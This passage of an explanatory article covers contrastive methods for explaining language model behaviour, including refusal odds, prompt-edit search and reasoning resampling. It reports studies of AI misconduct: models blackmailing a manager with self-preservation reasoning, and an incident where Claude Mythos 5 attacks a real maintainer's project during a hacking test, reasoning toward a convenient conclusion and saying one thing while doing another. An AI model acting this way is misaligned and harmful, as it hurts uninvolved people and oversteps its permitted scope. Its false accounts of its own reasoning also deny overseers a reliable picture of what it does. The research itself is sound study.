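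The three ways work best together. The user's foil shows which comparison matters, the samples show which other replies compete with it, and the written definitions determine which class each reply belongs to.

### Merging wordings that mean the same

A model can express one idea in many ways, and the idea's probability is split among the different wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose a model gives "tablet" a probability of 0.30, "computer" 0.25 and "PC" 0.20. The most likely word is "tablet", even though a computer is the most likely meaning, with a combined probability of 0.45.

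*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for whether merging synonyms could change which listed answer wins. It can't if all the unlisted wordings together have less probability than the gap between the two leading answers, though it can still change the odds between them. For example, if the leading answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 can't reverse their order, but the odds could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3, depending on which answer the other wordings belong to.

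For free text, a common method comes from research on detecting made-up answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure a model's uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. A program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each one entails the other. It then calculates

semantic entropy = −(sum of p · ln p over every group)

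where p is a group's probability. The result is 0 if every answer means the same and grows as the answers spread over more meanings. An explainer needs the groups but not necessarily the entropy.

Comparing every pair of replies is slow, so programs take shortcuts. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares each new reply with only one representative of each existing group. This assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, which can be false for refusals. "I can't help with that" is close to "I can't help with that, but a locksmith could", which is close to "A locksmith could help", but the first and last are different kinds of reply. The groups can then depend on the order in which the program reads the replies.

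Another shortcut groups replies whose numerical representations are similar. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that similarity is only a stand-in for having the same meaning. "You can open it yourself" and "You can't open it yourself" are similar sentences with opposite meanings.

The right rule for grouping answers also depends on the question being asked about the model. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts two solutions to a mathematical problem as the same if their final answers match, whatever the reasoning. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs a language model to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital" counts as the same answer as "Paris is the capital". This works for explaining why the model said Paris rather than Berlin. But if the user wants to know why the model sounded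 unsure, the same rule puts the fact (the hedged answer) and the foil (the confident one) in one group.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy. Most errors involved wordy refusals that should have been grouped together. Anyone explaining a refusal should therefore read a sample of the replies by hand.

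### A refusal with and without one sentence

In an invented example, a user asks a model how to open a safe and adds, "It belonged to my father, who died last month." The model refuses. To measure the effect of the added sentence, the explainer runs the prompt 100 times with it and 100 times without it, then sorts the replies into three groups.

| Prompt | Refuses | Answers in part | Asks a question | Odds of refusing over answering in part | Odds of refusing over asking |
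|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 60 | 30 | 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Without the sentence | 78 | 9 | 13 | 8.7 | 6.0 |

Adding the sentence makes refusing only twice as likely as answering in part, down from 8.7 times as likely, so it helps explain why the model sometimes answers in part rather than refusing. It doesn't explain why this user got a refusal, because it made refusing less likely. It also doesn't explain why the model refused rather than asking a question, because refusing is six times as likely as asking with or without the sentence.

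When the sentence is present, questions fall from 13 to 10 and refusals fall in the same proportion, because partial answers take a share from both. In the same way, adding a class to a classifier lowers the probability of every old class without changing the odds between them. Looking only at how often each reply occurs would therefore wrongly suggest that the sentence discourages questions.

These counts come from random samples, so another 200 runs would give somewhat different numbers. A standard way to estimate the error starts from the factor by which the odds changed, here 8.7 / 2 = 4.3. The standard error of the factor's natural logarithm is approximately

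square root of (1/60 + 1/30 + 1/78 + 1/9) = 0.42

Dividing and multiplying the factor by e^(1.96 × 0.42) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 9.8. The sentence almost certainly affects this contrast, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

For refusing over asking, the factor is 1 and the interval runs from 0.41 to 2.4. The sentence could have more than doubled these odds, or cut them by more than half, without the explainer noticing. The odds stayed at 6 in these samples, but that doesn't prove that the sentence has no effect. With 1,000 runs of each prompt and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.75 and 1.3.

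The formula assumes that every reply is in the right group. If the program had mistaken five of the 78 refusals for partial answers, the odds without the sentence would be 73 to 14, or 5.2 instead of 8.7. Small groups are the most sensitive to such mistakes.

As in Rastogi's test of stated reasons, the explainer should also try a neutral sentence of about the same length, such as "It is grey and stands in the hall by the door."

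### Searching for a prompt that changes the reply

Sampling with and without a sentence tests a reason that the explainer already suspects. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) instead searches for a reason by looking for a small change to the prompt that gives a reply with a different property. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B avoided a question about *right-wing* conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When asked only about conservatism, the model gave a reply that contradicted the first one.

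The method needs no classes. The user supplies a score that compares the old reply with the new one, and the program solves

minimise: difference between the old and new prompts
subject to: score ≥ δ

where δ is how different the replies have to be. One score measures how much less helpful the new reply is, and another measures how strongly it contradicts the old one. For summaries, a third score rewards prompts that stay similar while the replies diverge. The score does the work of a foil, since it defines which replies count as the alternative.

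The simpler of two search programs works as follows:

1. It splits the prompt into words or short phrases.
2. It removes each one in turn and has another language model fill the gap.
3. It runs every changed prompt and scores the replies.
4. If a score reaches δ, it stops and reports that prompt and reply.
5. Otherwise, it keeps the change with the highest score and repeats the process on the remaining phrases.

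The second program, CELL, limits how many times it runs the model, which matters for long documents. It starts from several changed prompts and concentrates on the most promising.

On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found a less preferred reply for 88% to 95% of the prompts and a contradictory one for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the length of the phrases. The edits averaged between a sixth and a third of the prompt's length in words. When Luss and colleagues asked a language model to edit the prompt instead, 12% to 15% of the new replies contradicted the old ones, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. The comparison favours CELL, because its search maximises a contradiction score from the same kind of classifier that evaluated the results.

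Only other models judged the explanations. Researchers ask people to predict a classifier's output, but Luss and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask them to predict a language model's reply. People could still predict a property of the reply, such as whether the model will refuse. In Yin and Neubig's study, students similarly predicted which of two words a model would choose.

The search also returns the easiest change it finds, which may not be the one the user cares about, and other edits could have worked too. Because the same prompt can give different replies by chance, an explainer should run the old and new prompts many times and compare the odds, as in the safe example, before concluding that the edit made the difference.

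### Replacing classes with examples

Some models produce no answer at all, only a *representation*, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, explain these representations by replacing the fact and the foil with two sets of examples. The first set, the *corpus*, contains examples of what the user has in mind, such as pictures of dogs. The second contains foils, such as pictures of cats. The quantity to explain is

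average similarity of the input to the corpus − average similarity of the input to the foils

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Any ordinary attribution method can divide this number among the input's features. A feature that increases the input's similarity to both sets equally gets a score near zero, as hooves do when the model compares a zebra with a horse.

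Lin and colleagues tested the method on three image models. On X-rays of bones and joints, they revealed the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked the average probability of the corpus's class. With integrated gradients, this average was 0.81 using both sets and 0.65 using the corpus alone. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the same method did slightly worse than one that only compared the image with itself (0.39 against 0.40). Performance could be good with a single example in the corpus, and sets of 20 or more gave similar results.

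These tests used random training images as foils, so the comparison was with an average image and had the same weakness as mean contrast. A user with a narrower question has to choose the foils deliberately.

Someone could adapt the method to the safe example by collecting 20 prompts that the chatbot refused and 20 that it answered in part. Attributions would then show which words move the user's prompt towards the refused ones inside the model. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, and even if it worked, it would explain only where the model places the prompt. The explainer would still have to edit the prompt and count replies to find out whether those words affect refusals.

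### Alternatives the model never gives

In the safe example, none of the 200 replies gave full instructions. If the user asks why the model refused rather than giving full instructions, the explainer can't calculate the odds, because one of the counts is zero. Even with zero in 100 samples, the probability of full instructions could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The *missing mass* is the total probability of outcomes that haven't appeared yet. The classic estimate, called Good-Turing, is the share of samples whose kind appears only once. If four of 100 replies were each the only one of their kind, about 4% of future replies would be expected to belong to kinds not yet seen. *SENECA* (2026) uses missing mass to estimate entropy from small samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* reports that common estimates of semantic entropy are too low, and that estimating how many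 meanings exist corrects this.

If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the explainer can write out the missing reply and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The result is only a lower limit on the probability of replies of that kind, because it covers a single wording. Even if every token of a 50-token reply has a probability of 80%, the whole reply has a probability of about one in 70,000.

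Another option is to list the missing alternative in a prompt and ask the model to choose. A method called *Self-Assessment* does this by turning groups of sampled replies into multiple-choice options. But listing options can change their relative odds, and choosing a description of a reply is a different task from writing the reply.

Looking for a change to the prompt that makes the alternative appear is often more informative. Suppose the model gives full instructions once the user claims to be a locksmith with the owner's written permission. The explainer can then remove these details one at a time until the instructions disappear. The explanation is that the model refused rather than giving full instructions because the original prompt lacked that information. If no change produces the alternative, the explainer can report only that the model never gave it under the conditions tried,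 and list them.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a sentence in that reasoning can be a cause of the answer, just as a sentence in the prompt can. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measures the effect of such a sentence by returning to a point in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there many times.

For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, where the model usually writes something else. They ignore continuations whose new sentence is too similar in meaning to the old one. Then they compare the final answers using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

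divergence = sum of p · ln(p / q) over every answer

Here p is an answer's probability without the sentence and q its probability with it. In the safe example, the formula gives 0.13 for the sentence about the father. This number shows that the sentence mattered but not which contrast it mattered for, so someone who asks about a particular foil also needs the odds.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model to ten difficult mathematical problems. They used resampling, in which the model writes something different in place of a sentence and carries on. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that did calculations. Calculations were most important in an older test, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. The two tests compare a sentence with different alternatives.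 Forcing an answer shows what happens if the model has to stop before a calculation, whereas with resampling the model may still do the calculation later.

A deleted idea can also return a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues remove it repeatedly until it no longer returns, and count the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, which they tested with four models, this took about one to four attempts for sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the AI's survival comes first. Fully removing these sentences changed the distribution of responses only slightly, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to moving a 50–50 choice by two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. A simpler version of the test, which allowed the ideas to return, had found little difference between the kinds of sentence.

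So the written reasoning gives little support to the explanation "it blackmailed the manager because it wanted to survive." Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that self-preservation played no part, because it could influence the model without appearing in the text.

They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on who writes it. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. Someone who inserts an unnatural sentence and sees no change may wrongly conclude that its content doesn't matter.

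In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, then moved parts of the reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning. To measure the effect of a sentence in a prompt, an explainer therefore has to delete the sentence and regenerate all the reasoning, because the old reasoning retains part of the sentence's influence.

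### Replaying an agent's action

The same approach can test an explanation of an agent's action. The explainer returns to the moment before the action, changes one fact and lets the agent continue. If the agent acted because it lacked a fact, supplying that fact should make the alternative action more likely.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, investigated using replays. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. It had referred to the people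 it targeted as if they were simulated characters, so one possible explanation was that it attacked rather than stopping because it didn't have enough evidence that they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation with no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. The researchers took such a summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced its misleading references to simulation with neutral wording. They then added 0 to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and ran each version 25 times.

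Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. This rules out the simplest form of the explanation, that it attacked only because its notes didn't say the maintainer was real. The attacks also didn't depend on the misleading wording, which the researchers had removed. When they added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs, so stopping was a possible alternative.

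The researchers added several clarifications at once, so the replays don't show the effect of each one. If no clarification makes an attack more likely, none of them could have stopped it alone, since all 16 together didn't. Smaller effects are harder to rule out, because even when all 25 runs end the same way, the true rate of stopping could be as high as 11%. A clarification could also make the model less inclined to attack without changing the outcome of any run.

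Supplying a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model accepts it. Despite the clarifications, Mythos 5 sometimes concluded that the maintainer was simulated, so this conclusion may still have contributed to the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often gave bad reasons for this conclusion. For example, it treated the maintainer's public use of AI coding tools as a sign of a staged character, although many real developers use them. They listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this one-sidedness as motivated reasoning towards completing the task, and suspect that training encouraged it. They couldn't confirm the role of training from the replays, because they had no access to details of the training.

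Mythos 5's answers to direct questions predicted its actions poorly. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this kind of gap between answers and actions. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, the gap was clear in only three. Asking an agent what it would do, or what it thinks of an action, is therefore no substitute for replaying the situation.

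The explanation also depends on how the foil is defined. The researchers sorted the outcomes into five categories, then merged them into "continued attacking" and "did not". Models that stopped usually left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. The replays therefore help explain why a model attacked rather than stopping, but not why it didn't undo the damage or warn anyone.

Two models can also stop for different reasons. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Opus 5 mostly gave harm or the limits of the task as its reason for not going through with an attack, while Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A researcher could test those reasons by removing the obstacle in a simulation and checking whether the attack goes ahead.

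The newer model Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so the researchers can't tell whether it stopped because the attack was wrong or because it suspected a test. To find out, they would need another contrast, between scenarios that look like tests and equally harmful ones that don't.

### Can the explainer get any answer they want?

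An explainer working with a fixed class set can choose a convenient foil but can't change the classes. When the output is open-ended, they also choose the unit, the groups and the rule for merging. A critic could object that this much freedom lets the explainer support almost any explanation.

In the safe example, a company that wanted to show that its chatbot responds to bereaved users could mislead readers by merging partial answers and questions into "engages with the request". The odds of refusing over engaging are 1.5 with the sentence and 3.5 without it. Readers would probably conclude that the sentence makes the model more willing both to answer and to ask, but the odds of refusing over asking are the same with and without it.

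But regrouping can't produce just any result, because the replies limit what it can show. Adding the sentence divided the odds of refusing over answering in part by 4.3, and the odds of refusing over asking by 1. For the merged group, the factor is 2.4. A merged group's factor always lies between the factors for its parts, because

(30 + 10) / (9 + 13) lies between 30/9 and 10/13

and all three factors are 1.3 (78/60) times one of these ratios. Merging alternatives can therefore hide or dilute an effect, but it can't create one that is larger than the effect on every part. It can also make two opposite effects cancel out, so a factor of 1 for a broad group is weak evidence that nothing changed.

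This lets others check the explanation if the explainer publishes the prompts, the replies and the definitions of the groups. A critic can split "engages with the request" into its two parts and find that only partial answers became more likely relative to refusals. They can also try another merging rule, add a foil or sample the model again. If the result holds under reasonable changes, it doesn't depend on one convenient grouping; otherwise, the explainer has to state which grouping it depends on.

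An explainer who publishes everything can still try many groupings and report the best one. If they test 20 contrasts that the sentence doesn't affect, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. They can guard against this by using one batch of replies to define the groups and a fresh batch to measure the odds. In the safe example, they would decide what separates a refusal from a partial answer, and which group "I can't help, but a locksmith could" belongs in, before running the second batch.
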